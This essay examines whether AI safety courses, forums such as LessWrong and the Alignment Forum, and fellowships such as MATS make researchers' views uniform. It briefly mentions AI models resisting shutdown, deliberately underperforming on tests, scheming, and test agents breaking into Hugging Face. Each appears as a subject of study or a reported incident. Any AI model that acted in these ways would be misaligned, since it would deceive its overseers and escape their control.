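A count of the core readings gives a rough idea of whose thinking the courses pass on. The count covers most sessions of AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety as they stood in spring and summer 2026, but leaves out optional texts and the sessions where learners choose among several companies or threats. Each reading counts toward the country where its first author worked at the time or, for a video or podcast, where its producer is based. BlueDot's own explainers count as British because BlueDot was in London when it published them.

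| Course | Core readings | United States | Britain | Elsewhere | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 23 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Technical AI Safety | 35 | 10 | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Both, without repeats | 55 | 23 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

BlueDot Impact's public reading lists, such as *Unit 1* of AGI Strategy and *Unit 1* of the technical course, give titles but no authors. The count therefore depends on matching titles to known publications, and a few matches may be wrong. Some of the 16 unplaced readings have titles too general to match, and others come from independent writers or film-makers with no clear base.

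Of the 39 readings with a known country, 37 come from the United States or Britain. Even if all the readings with no known country came from elsewhere, these two countries would account for two thirds of the total. Six institutions produced 21 of the 39: BlueDot (six), Anthropic (four), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (four), the evaluation organisation METR (three), Google DeepMind (two) and the research institute RAND (two).

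A reading's country is only a rough guide to which hub it came from, though. Six of the 13 American readings in AGI Strategy come from people at Georgetown or RAND, neither of which has its headquarters in the Bay Area. But all ten American readings in the technical course come from Bay Area organisations or researchers, and nearly all its British ones come from London or Oxford, so the technical course is much closer to what a sceptic would predict. Where authors work is also a poor guide to where they come from. Helen Toner, who wrote three of the Georgetown readings, grew up in Australia.

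### Facts, framings and priorities

Some of the course material is technical fact. For example, one core reading explains how companies train a model on ratings from people or from another AI system. Researchers in Jakarta and London need to know this equally, and learning it makes them alike only in the way that two surgeons who know the same anatomy are alike. If the explanation contains a mistake, experiments have a good chance of revealing it.

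Framings are harder to correct because they determine what counts as the problem. In late September 2026, the unit on harm in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* had sessions on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse. There are reasons to put these first, but another course designer might have given a session to unemployment or to safeguards that fail in languages other than English. BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance* has a similar boundary. When asked whether it covers corporate governance or AI ethics, BlueDot says the course focuses on frontier AI and AGI.

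Other readings recommend what to work on. The technical course includes Anthropic's list of research directions for AI safety, and both courses end with a unit in which learners choose a focus and plan what to do next. Learners therefore choose a problem right after spending several weeks with one set of framings. If the courses do homogenize the field, they probably have the largest effect on this choice, because a person's beliefs about AI may keep changing for years, while her first project determines which mentors and employers notice her.

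The framing also affects who applies. BlueDot Impact aims its AGI Strategy course at people who have read some essays and "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan". Someone who thinks AGI is a marketing slogan is unlikely to sign up, so if everyone who finishes the course takes AGI seriously, that may be partly because the advertisement attracted people who already did.

### A second textbook, written in France

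The *AI Safety Atlas* is a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, known as CeSIA. In 2025, ENAIS used it for the technical track of AI Safety Collab and used BlueDot's syllabus for the governance track. A textbook with a different outlook would weaken the claim that everyone learns the same things.

*AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) covers much the same ground on evaluations as Lucía's BlueDot unit. BlueDot's session is titled "Evaluations: AI can, but will it?", and the *Atlas* makes the same distinction between what a model can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do by default (its propensities). Both pay particular attention to deception and cyberattacks. The *Atlas* adds a third category, tests of whether safety measures still work when a model tries to get round them. BlueDot covers these tests in a later unit on control.

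The *Atlas* and BlueDot's course differ in emphasis. The *Atlas* covers the history and limits of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It also discusses why no test can prove that a model lacks an ability, and how a model might deliberately underperform. It warns of "safetywashing", presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. None of BlueDot's four core readings on evaluations appears to be about safetywashing.

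This chapter of the *Atlas*, at least, explains the same outlook that BlueDot does. This is to be expected, because CeSIA's stated aim was to gather scattered resources into one reference, and a faithful survey of a literature uses that literature's categories. A second explanation still has some value, because if BlueDot's account of a test is muddled, readers of the *Atlas* won't pick up the same confusion. But if the whole literature is wrong to expect that dangerous tendencies will show up in tests of single models, both groups of readers will make the same mistake.

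The French book, the *Atlas*, may even offer less variety in one respect, because it is a continuous account from one organisation, whereas Lucía's four texts come from several authors who don't all agree.

Local syllabuses can depend on the hubs as much as the *Atlas* does. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, has its own eight-week course, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Three of the four core readings listed in its *Week 2* come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. New syllabuses also borrow from old ones. A commenter on the forum post *How educational courses help build fields*, who was considering a course on agent foundations, expected to "lift heavily" from earlier courses, several of them from the hubs. Another suggestion there was to interview three to five experts about what matters most.

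### How many researchers took a course

No published figure shows what share of AI safety researchers took an introductory course. The nearest evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on reducing global catastrophic risks. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Respondents were asked for the four most important influences on their career paths, without being given any suggested answers. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, published the results in 2026.

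University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25 per cent), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, by 66 (20 per cent). Only five people (2 per cent) named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, BlueDot's forerunner. This seems to count against the view that the course formed the field.

But the question was about the biggest influences, and a person can take a course without ranking it among their top four. BlueDot had reported a total of only about 1,300 people by the end of 2023, so most of its graduates could not have been in the survey. The figure for university groups probably also includes some of the course's influence. Two of the eight career stories in Asya's post involve the course. Adam took it in a reading group run by students at Harvard. Ryan completed the first version during his physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, then went on to the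 pilot of MATS and now helps run the program.

The survey's sample wasn't neutral either. Coefficient Giving, which funds BlueDot, MATS and many university groups, wanted to learn how well its grants had worked.

It is unclear from BlueDot's figures whether most AI safety researchers have done the readings or only a small minority. BlueDot says on its homepage that 25 per cent of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, and that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. If the 25 per cent applied to all 10,000 people trained, about 2,500 would have found such roles, which could be most of the field. But BlueDot also says that hundreds of the people it has trained now do this work, which might be a tenth of the field. Both claims may be true, since "graduates" presumably excludes people who dropped out and the 25 per cent rate may be for recent courses.

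BlueDot doesn't appear to have published a breakdown of participants by country. Individual accounts show that the course reaches people far from the AI safety hubs, but not how many. In *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course*, someone who works on science and innovation in Nigeria praises the course for treating AGI as a strategic matter of incentives, coordination failures and institutional capacity. The framing evidently appealed to this participant, though it may also have fitted what a person in that job already believed.

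### The case for common training

The 2020 forum post mentioned the simplest defence of common training, that shared concepts save newcomers time. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, gave a stronger one in *The Essential Tension*, a 1959 lecture at a conference on scientific talent where people admired free and unconventional thinkers. Kuhn pointed out that science students spend years on textbooks and standard problems, with little encouragement to look for alternatives, yet science keeps producing new ideas. He thought the training was part of the reason, because scientists need to know exactly what the accepted theory predicts to notice when a measurement contradicts it. A good scientist therefore has to be both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. Kuhn added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the profession as a whole needs both qualities, so different people can supply them.

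In one of Lucía's four readings, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind re-examined reports that models had resisted being shut down, and traced the behaviour largely to ambiguous instructions. They could do this because they knew the claim and the usual test well enough to see what else might explain the result. The correction came from people inside the tradition, and BlueDot now teaches it.

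Kuhn's argument works less well for the rest of the syllabus. He had in mind mature sciences, whose theories make exact predictions, and much of AI safety has nothing comparable. For example, no measurement could soon contradict a learner's new belief that authoritarianism is one of the main dangers of AI. But 30 hours of study is a brief exposure to a tradition compared with a physicist's years of training, so an introductory course probably gives people less of both the discipline and the conformity that Kuhn described.

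Defenders can also point out that the syllabuses include disagreement. The core readings of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* on interpretability include Hendrycks's argument that interpretability research is misguided. *Unit 5* of BlueDot Impact's governance course, titled "Contested Questions", covers whether anyone should slow AI development, and who. AGI Strategy now has a session on objections. These are real disputes, and a learner who has read both sides is less likely to defer to the first expert she meets.

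The placement of the sceptical texts weakens this point a little. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, the core readings for the spring 2026 session on whether AI progress will speed up included a general account of the disagreement, but "The case for multi-decade AI timelines" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" were optional. A busy learner who read only the core texts would have learned that sceptics exist but not read their work.

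Syllabuses change quickly too, which should stop a bad argument from surviving for years. The opening unit of the 2023 alignment course included "AGI Safety From First Principles" and "Four Background Claims", neither of which is among the 55 core readings counted above. As recently as April 2026, AGI Strategy had a unit called "Defence in Depth" and sessions on gradual disempowerment and the collapse of critical infrastructure. By late September, BlueDot had replaced that unit with one on strategies for the transition to AGI and added a session on the July incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. But BlueDot's changes reach groups on several continents at about the same time, so they make this year's learners differ from last year's without adding variety among people taking the course in the same month.

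The remaining defence is that groups can adapt the material, but experience with this has been mixed. BlueDot, the largest supplier, once tried organising courses jointly with a few local groups. A staff member recalled that the groups always wanted changes, such as different readings, translated texts or their own facilitators, and that the arrangement could create more work than it saved. He thought most of the changes were probably unnecessary. Translation is also difficult because BlueDot doesn't own many of the readings, so a group may need permission from each original publisher.

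An organiser of AI Safety Collab replied that most groups would accept a standard course in exchange for help, especially if they couldn't otherwise run one, and that groups with strong preferences should run their own. This is sensible advice, but the groups most likely to take the standard course are also the ones whose local knowledge the field is most likely to lack, such as three volunteers in a city with no AI safety researchers. A student group at MIT has the people and contacts to write its own syllabus, but it is in the middle of the American research world.

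## LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as common reading

A course ends after a few weeks, but someone who starts reading LessWrong regularly may continue for years. New posts are free to read and appear in Buenos Aires and Berkeley at the same time. The forum could therefore do more than any syllabus to get people in different countries thinking about the same things in the same week. It also lets someone in Buenos Aires publicly tell a well-known researcher that he is wrong.

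Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to practise better reasoning, and most of its posts are now about AI. The moderators explain in their guide for newcomers that users expect one another to know certain ideas. Many of these come from the Sequences, about 700 blog posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. Much of this shared background is also common elsewhere. Yudkowsky once estimated that 60 per cent of the Sequences was standard opinion and only 15 per cent was original.

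### Votes, ranking and curation

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Users also have karma, which is the sum of what their writing has earned, and users with more karma have more voting power. According to a table by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote is worth 1 point from a new user, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma and 10 from a user with 25,000, up to a maximum of 16.

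On LessWrong, a user with 25,000 karma can cancel ordinary upvotes from ten newcomers with a single strong downvote. The moderators want people who have earned the community's trust to have more influence than new arrivals. But users earn that trust by writing things that existing members like, so the system could keep rewarding the same tastes. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post about the similar system on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that concentrated karma worsens groupthink because a fairly small number of people influence which discussions everyone else sees.

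Weighted votes can also protect dissent. A veteran who disagrees with a careful post can upvote it enough to offset downvotes from ten hostile newcomers, as easily as she can downvote it out of sight. There seem to be no published figures on which happens more often.

LessWrong readers can cast two separate votes on a comment, one on whether they want to see more like it and one on whether they agree with it. A comment can therefore rise to the top of a discussion even when most voters disagree with it. This is probably the site's best protection for unpopular opinions, if people use the two votes as intended. Posts lack this protection because readers have only one vote to express both judgements.

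The front page sorts posts by a mixture of karma and age. In its FAQ, parts of which are out of date, LessWrong gives the formula as the one used by Hacker News, a technology news site. Programmers usually write that formula as

Score = (p − 1) / (t + 2)^1.8

where p is the post's points and t its age in hours. A two-hour-old post with 11 points scores 10/12.1, or about 0.82. One strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma takes it to 21 points and doubles the score. Even if nobody else voted, the post would then take nearly two more hours to sink back to 0.82, and during that time more people would see it and could vote for it. A few early votes from established users can therefore have a large effect on what others read. On the other hand, age counts so heavily that no post stays at the top for long, and yesterday's favourite soon makes way for somebody's objection to it.

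The moderators also choose about three posts a week that they consider especially good and email them to subscribers. In January 2025 the list had over 30,000 subscribers, and typically more than half of them opened the email. A handful of people therefore choose three posts a week for some 15,000 readers. If the moderators favor posts that fit their own views of AI, this could considerably narrow the range of views among readers. But a curated post that criticizes a popular idea also reaches all those readers, including many who would never have looked for it.

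LessWrong's FAQ does not break the mailing list down by country, so it doesn't show how many of these readers live outside the hubs.

Another rule limits the front page, which visitors see by default, to posts that try to explain rather than persuade and are likely to stay relevant. Other posts stay on the author's personal page, and readers can choose to add them to what they see. The rule disadvantages angry critics of the field, but it applies equally to people trying to rally its supporters.

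### Getting past the moderators

LessWrong tells new users that a first post is "a bit like an application" to a university, and moderators check each new user's first contribution. New users can make three comments a day and one post a week until they gain karma. When the checks were new, a moderator reported rejecting about nine comments a day, while only two or three a day from newish users met the standard. Most rejected comments were probably bad, but a filter this strict could easily remove unfamiliar ideas too.

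Moderators may reject a contribution that repeats a mistake discussed in the Sequences or ignores arguments already made on the site, and they hold writing about AI to a particularly high standard. A newcomer who thinks the usual arguments start from the wrong assumptions must therefore learn them well enough to answer them. The 2020 forum post described in the first section contains a similar complaint about mandatory reading.

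The guide allows newcomers to question positions that are common on LessWrong, as long as they respond to the existing case. Readers, in turn, are supposed to welcome good objections and say what would change their minds. The site also publishes rejected contributions, without the author's name, so that anyone can check the moderators' decisions. An outsider's rejected idea therefore remains available, though few people are likely to read through the rejected posts to find it.

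LessWrong's rules on AI-written text may affect people outside English-speaking countries more than others. Under a 2026 policy, the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its test for AI writing. Authors must put text that an AI system has substantially edited in a labelled block, and a new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of such blocks. Light AI editing is allowed. The moderators say that readers want to know what a person actually believes, and that AI rewording can change a claim without the author noticing.

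That is a good reason, but the policy's lists of what counts as AI output don't mention translation. Lucía, who thinks in Spanish, might write a post herself and have an AI system translate it into English. She would then have to wonder whether her argument counted as machine-written, a problem a native speaker in Berkeley wouldn't have. We don't know how many people give up at this point.

### Who gets into the Alignment Forum

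The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is more selective. Everything on it also appears on LessWrong, but only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. They can also promote other people's writing to it from LessWrong. The forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, published in August 2021, puts the number of members at 50 to 100.

A candidate normally becomes a member of the Alignment Forum by posting good work on LessWrong until several existing members are excited about it. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The forum's FAQ lists seven organisations whose researchers and collaborators make up the membership, including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. All seven had their main offices in the Bay Area, London or Oxford. So, at least in 2021, people from these hubs were choosing what appeared on the field's main research forum.

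*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* records a dispute over how the forum admits members. A researcher who had co-written a review of interpretability work applied three times and got an answer only because an acquaintance asked on their behalf. The researcher warned that admitting people by trust could make the forum look like "an old boys' club". Outsiders had to post on LessWrong and hope that a member would notice. By the researcher's account, it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there.

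A site administrator replied that members act more like curators than authors, so the team has to trust their judgement. While planning the forum, the team consulted researchers, and nearly all of them refused to join an open one because open forums attract so much poor writing. The administrator also pointed out that outsiders can read everything and comment through LessWrong, whereas most academic discussion happens in private.

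Both have a point, because they were talking about different kinds of openness. The forum lets far more people see the conversation than a workshop in Berkeley would, but it is letting more people take part that would bring new ideas into the field. The 2021 FAQ partly addressed the complaint by allowing anyone to submit a post for review, promising a decision within three days and guaranteeing at least a one-sentence explanation of a rejection.

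The number of authors also suggests that the Alignment Forum was never entirely closed to non-members. By 2021 several hundred researchers, several times the number of members, had contributed about 2,000 posts. The forum doesn't list their locations, though, and many may have been colleagues of members.

The field's tastes have also changed since the forum's early days. The forum's team asked 34 early users to rate what they wanted to read on a scale from 1 to 5. Theoretical work of the kind done at MIRI averaged 4.4, slightly above machine learning research at 4.2. In the 2024 AE Studio survey, alignment researchers were least enthusiastic about theoretical work. The two polls asked different people different questions, but a change this large is hard to explain if a small group of curators was preserving its favourite subject.

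One reader's experience shows that a forum's reading list can influence what someone reads far more than its editors intend. In late 2021 a newcomer found the FAQ's list of four introductory series and took it literally, starting with the one on the theory of agents because it came first. The newcomer found it a confusing introduction and didn't realise for some time that there was anything important to read beyond the four. A later commenter on the same page complained that the list had nothing on interpretability.

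### What an early upvote does

An experiment on another website showed that earlier votes can change later ones. For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit to randomly give comments an artificial first upvote, an artificial first downvote or no added vote. Randomization was necessary to separate the effect of the first vote from the quality of the comment. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*.

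According to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social influence bias*, an artificial upvote made a positive rating 32 per cent more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25 per cent on average, for example from 8 points to 10. Other users tended to correct artificial downvotes, so these did not have the opposite effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, described the result as path dependence, meaning that the order in which votes arrive affects a comment's final score.

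If LessWrong works the same way, early approval makes popular posts look more popular than they deserve, while early disapproval of a dissenter does less lasting harm. The effect could be larger there, since a single strong vote can be worth ten ordinary ones. It could also be smaller, because people may judge a long technical argument more carefully than a comment on a news story, and because the separate agreement vote gives them another way to follow the majority. Muchnik and colleagues found that herding depended on the topic, so the average effect on one site is a poor guide to a site that covers different topics.

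More importantly for the sceptic's argument, the experiment measured ratings, not beliefs. A reader in Jakarta might upvote a post partly because others had, while still thinking it is wrong. Early votes do affect which posts she sees first, and over the years that could influence which problems she chooses to work on, even if no single vote changed her mind.

### A community that publishes for itself

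Besides its complaint about voting, the Transformer article argues that AI safety researchers have built a separate system for training, funding and publishing, and so escape the scrutiny that outsiders would give their work. The forums are part of that system. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. He reported in 2023 that some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, some didn't know how to write such papers, and others were too busy or didn't want to.

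The article gives two examples of the harm this may do. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and reinvent existing methods. This is wasteful, but it is weak evidence of uniform thinking, because people who reinvent a method have reached it independently. Uniformity may instead be spreading into academia. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that student demand had pushed some academics into mechanistic interpretability.

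The second example comes closer to correlated error. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to find language and saw it where it wasn't. Summerfield and colleagues observed that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the papers on scheming, and that people who fear rogue AI may over-interpret signs of it. They take the risk seriously, and they work in London, one of the field's hubs.

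The people Transformer interviewed also made a reasonable case for the present system. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years may see writing papers as standing around. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that machine learning researchers have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter.

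Peer review in computer science is also in a poor state. So many overworked reviewers were handing papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice. According to the article, discussion on LessWrong is detailed, quick and in good faith, which is rare in traditional venues. Anyone can read the work for free, which helps a researcher in Kampala who has no university library or money to fly to a conference. Critics of insularity tend to undervalue this advantage.

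Fast, open discussion doesn't guarantee that the people best placed to find a flaw will comment, however. A post may get fifty comments within a day from readers who all learned the subject on the same site, and still contain a flaw that one slower reviewer from another discipline might have found.

The claim that a few agendas dominate is harder to assess. Transformer's main example is mechanistic interpretability, but the article also mentions that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of that work. Neel Nanda, who leads the team concerned, argued for the change in an essay that was widely read on LessWrong, the forum that had helped make mechanistic interpretability popular.

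### Safety and ethics as separate networks

There is now quantitative evidence for one part of the charge of insularity. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller examined how often AI safety researchers write papers with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. From 102,329 papers presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, with 20,690 authors.

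They then drew a network linking any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set. Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same field. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same people.

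Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two fields, which they present as a sign that the connection is fragile. The figure was still 86.4 per cent when the field labels were shuffled, so very little of this concentration has to do with the division between safety and ethics. Nearly all of it comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have a great many co-authors.

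Roytburg and Miller didn't record where researchers worked, so their study provides no direct evidence about geography. A collaboration between safety researchers in Beijing and Berkeley raises the measured insularity as much as one between two in the same office. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, so it covers people who publish at conferences, while Transformer's complaint is mainly about those who don't. Since papers normally list their authors' institutions, someone could add locations to the data and find out whether safety researchers outside the hubs work with ethics researchers more than those inside them do.

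If safety and ethics researchers rarely collaborate, as the central finding suggests, each group may miss what the other knows. But they are also less likely to share mistakes, and the less correlated their judgements are, the closer they come to being independent. A government that consulted both groups might get better advice than if they had spent ten years reading the same forum and settling their differences.

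### Whether talking all the time does harm

Philosophers of science have studied this possibility with simple mathematical models. The best known is by Kevin Zollman of Carnegie Mellon University, who set it out in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and developed it in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

His motivating case in the second paper is the stomach ulcer. Some early researchers suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large 1954 study of stomach biopsies found none, probably because of the stain it used. Most researchers then turned to acid as the explanation. Because they all knew about the same misleading result, almost nobody kept looking for bacteria until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the bacterial theory and were right.

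In the model, a group of researchers must choose between two options whose success rates they don't know. Each round has four steps.

1. Each researcher picks the option she currently thinks is better.
2. She tries it a fixed number of times and counts the successes.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.
4. She updates her estimates and the next round begins.

A researcher's starting opinion works as if she had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures, which makes her estimate of the success rate *a*/(*a* + *b*). After she sees *s* successes in *n* new trials, her estimate becomes (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

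An invented example shows how a network can matter. Six teams, A to F, are choosing between two tests for hidden behaviour in AI models. Suppose everyone knows that the old test catches the behaviour half the time. The new test catches it 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows that yet. Teams A and D start out remembering three successes in five tries with the new test, so they use it. The other four remember two in five, so they use the old test.

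In the first round A and D each try the new test ten times and are unlucky. A gets three successes and D gets five. If all six teams read the same forum, everyone sees eight successes in twenty. The hopeful teams' estimate falls to (3 + 8)/25 = 0.44 and the others' remains at 0.40. All six now prefer the old test, so nobody tries the new one again and no new evidence can correct the mistake.

If the teams are instead arranged in a ring, each sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours. Team A lowers its estimate to 6/15 = 0.40 after its own three successes and gives up on the new test. D, on the opposite side, never sees A's unlucky results, so its estimate is 8/15 = 0.53 and it carries on. In the second round D gets six successes out of ten. Its neighbours C and E have now seen 11 successes in 20, which brings their estimate to 13/25 = 0.52, and they switch to the new test.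 In time, B and F may see enough successes from C and E to switch as well.

In Zollman's simulations, groups with fewer connections settled on the better option more often but took longer. In a ring of sixty teams where only one favors a good method, the method can spread just one place in each direction per round, so it needs about thirty rounds to reach the far side. A fully connected group could adopt it after one round. Zollman also found that stubbornness could replace isolation, because researchers who start with strong opinions go on testing different options even when they hear everyone's results. But when a group was both stubborn and poorly connected, people held on to bad options for too long.

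*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) challenged the result by running the same kind of model with many other settings. Sparse networks did better only in a narrow range of those settings, where the problem was hard because the group was small, each round produced little evidence, and the two options were nearly equally good. Outside that range, more connected groups found the truth just as reliably, and faster.

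With ten trials each, teams A and D of the six have about a 13 per cent chance of results poor enough to make the whole connected group give up after one round. With 100 trials each, the chance is less than 1 in 500. A group that gathers plenty of evidence is rarely misled by it, so sharing results does it very little harm.

Some parts of AI safety probably fall inside the narrow range and others outside it. An engineer comparing two ways of detecting deceptive answers can run thousands of trials in an afternoon, and she should share her results with everyone. But only a few people work on agent foundations, and they rarely, if ever, get results that distinguish good approaches from bad ones. One influential post calling an approach hopeless could end all work on it. If the model is any guide, having some researchers who don't read the forum would be useful for this second kind of research,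 not the first.

Zollman's model also leaves out much of what happens on a forum. Its researchers share their raw results honestly and never simply take a respected colleague's word. LessWrong's users mostly share arguments and opinions, and a persuasive essay may contain no new evidence. This could make constant communication more harmful than it is in the model. But argument can also expose a bad inference without new data, a benefit the model omits.

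Evidence from real science is scarcer, but Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans provide some in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (eLife, 2019). They compared 51,292 claims about how a drug or other chemical affects a gene, drawn from 3,363 articles, with standardised measurements of such effects from a large automated programme. A claim counted as replicated if the programme found an effect in the same direction.

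Claims that appeared in a single paper replicated 19 per cent more often than chance would predict. Claims supported by several papers replicated 45.5 per cent more often, although the confidence interval runs from about 22 to 74 per cent. Danchev and colleagues also tested whether the kind of community mattered, using 2,493 claims with at least two findings each. Claims supported by separate teams using different methods were more likely to replicate than claims whose papers shared authors, used similar methods and came from a community centred on a few prolific people.

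This fits the worry about the scheming papers, where the same names recur. But the study is observational, and centralized communities may differ in other ways, such as working on newer or harder questions. Also, thousands of claims about genes can be checked at once against an outside measurement, which AI safety mostly lacks.

Danchev and colleagues measured shared people and methods, not geographic distance. By their standard, an AI safety team in Seoul and one in Cape Town would overlap in their methods if both ran the same evaluation code from a London laboratory.

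## Fellowships run from the hubs

A fellowship puts a newcomer in much closer contact with hub researchers than a course or a forum does. She usually works full time for two or three months in an office with people doing similar work, and meets her mentor every week. Fellowships also turn most applicants away, so those who finish one may have thought like their mentors before they arrived.

### The main programmes

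The programme in Lucía's story is MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the programme had its biggest round yet that summer, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Pivotal runs a smaller fellowship in London. SPAR is entirely online, accepts part-timers and pays no stipend.

| Programme | Place | Length | Fellows per round | Applicants accepted | Must fellows move? |
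|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2026 | Berkeley and London | 10 to 12 weeks | about 120 | 5.7% | Usually, with remote places by exception |
| Pivotal, 2026 | London | 9 weeks | about 25 | – | Yes |
| SPAR, 2025 | Online | – | about 300 | – | No |

The acceptance rate for MATS comes from *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), which counts 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026. It is one of a set of analyses on a website without MATS branding. They appear to use MATS's internal records, but they are unsigned, so their figures need some caution. However, this acceptance rate is close to the 4.3 per cent that MATS's co-director gave for summer 2025.

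Several other programmes do similar work. ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge and gives biographies of 26 people in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*. In London, ARENA takes about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16, according to Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs the Astra fellowship, and Anthropic also has a fellowship. AI Safety Camp, which is remote like SPAR, started in 2018.

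Thomas-Walters also cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The whole field had just over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. Unless the field is growing extremely fast, many fellows won't find a research post, and employers will narrow the pool considerably after the fellowships end.

### From the application to the first job

MATS asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another of the unsigned analyses, compares these scores with mentors' final lists of preferred applicants. Mentors listed 3.8 per cent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth and 15.1 per cent in the highest-scoring fifth.

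This apparent filter on beliefs has a modest effect on the group. Based on the average score of each fifth, all applicants averaged about 69 and those on the mentors' lists about 77. Roughly two in five of those listed came from the lower three fifths.

The score may also measure preparation more than conviction. Someone who has read widely about AI risk can guess the expected order without agreeing with it, and will probably write a better application too. On the empirical track, the largest, a formula based on research, technical and soft skills decided who reached the mentors. It did not include the ranking of risks. Yet in the whole pool, applicants who scored low on the ranking were less likely to reach the mentors. We would expect this if people who know the field's usual priorities also tend to have those skills.

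Previous involvement in AI safety hardly mattered in itself. A randomly chosen applicant from the mentors' lists had taken part in more kinds of AI safety activity than a randomly chosen other applicant about 53 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Lucía's course and local group probably helped her mainly by leading to a good project, and much less by appearing on her application form.

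In a comment on Thomas-Walters's post, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, wrote that mentors decide who gets in and that MATS cannot make them work with someone they don't want. Pivotal gave mentors a similar role in 2025, when it began asking people to apply to particular mentors instead of matching them after admission. A mentor can therefore choose applicants who share her view of AI risk. The evidence is better on which skills mentors prefer. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, an unsigned analysis, finds that interpretability mentors gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

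Applications are also a poor guide to how well someone will do. The site's May 2026 overview reports that, in three earlier rounds, people's applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of them. Mentors who wanted to recruit people who think like them might struggle, since an outlook is probably at least as hard to judge from a form as research ability.

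Much of the choice of research problem is made before a fellow arrives. MATS groups its mentors into streams, each with its own research agenda, and applicants apply to streams. MATS's *Autumn 2026* explains how fellows get a project in eight of them. In two, on scheming models and on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction. In three, fellows choose from a list or a set of pitches, though mentors in two of these also welcome fellows' own ideas. In two others, the project is settled in discussion. In the eighth, on biosecurity, fellows have wide latitude, but the mentor has to agree that a project is useful and workable.

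In the stream run by researchers at Anthropic, for example, researchers pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, then submit their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and has the largest say over its milestones. Fellows can pitch projects too, but they have only just arrived, and the researchers' projects come with a mentor who already wants the work done.

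The mentors in this stream also share infrastructure to make fellows' work easier. If it includes code for running experiments, a bug in that code could cause the same error in several fellows' results.

The effect of daily contact is harder to assess. MATS strongly encourages people to come in person because it considers everyday contact with other fellows and local researchers a core part of the programme. At lunch, Lucía would hear which results people believed and which papers they thought were nonsense. Application scores and project descriptions don't record these conversations. MATS and Pivotal both value this contact, but their recruitment material doesn't measure its effect on anyone's opinions.

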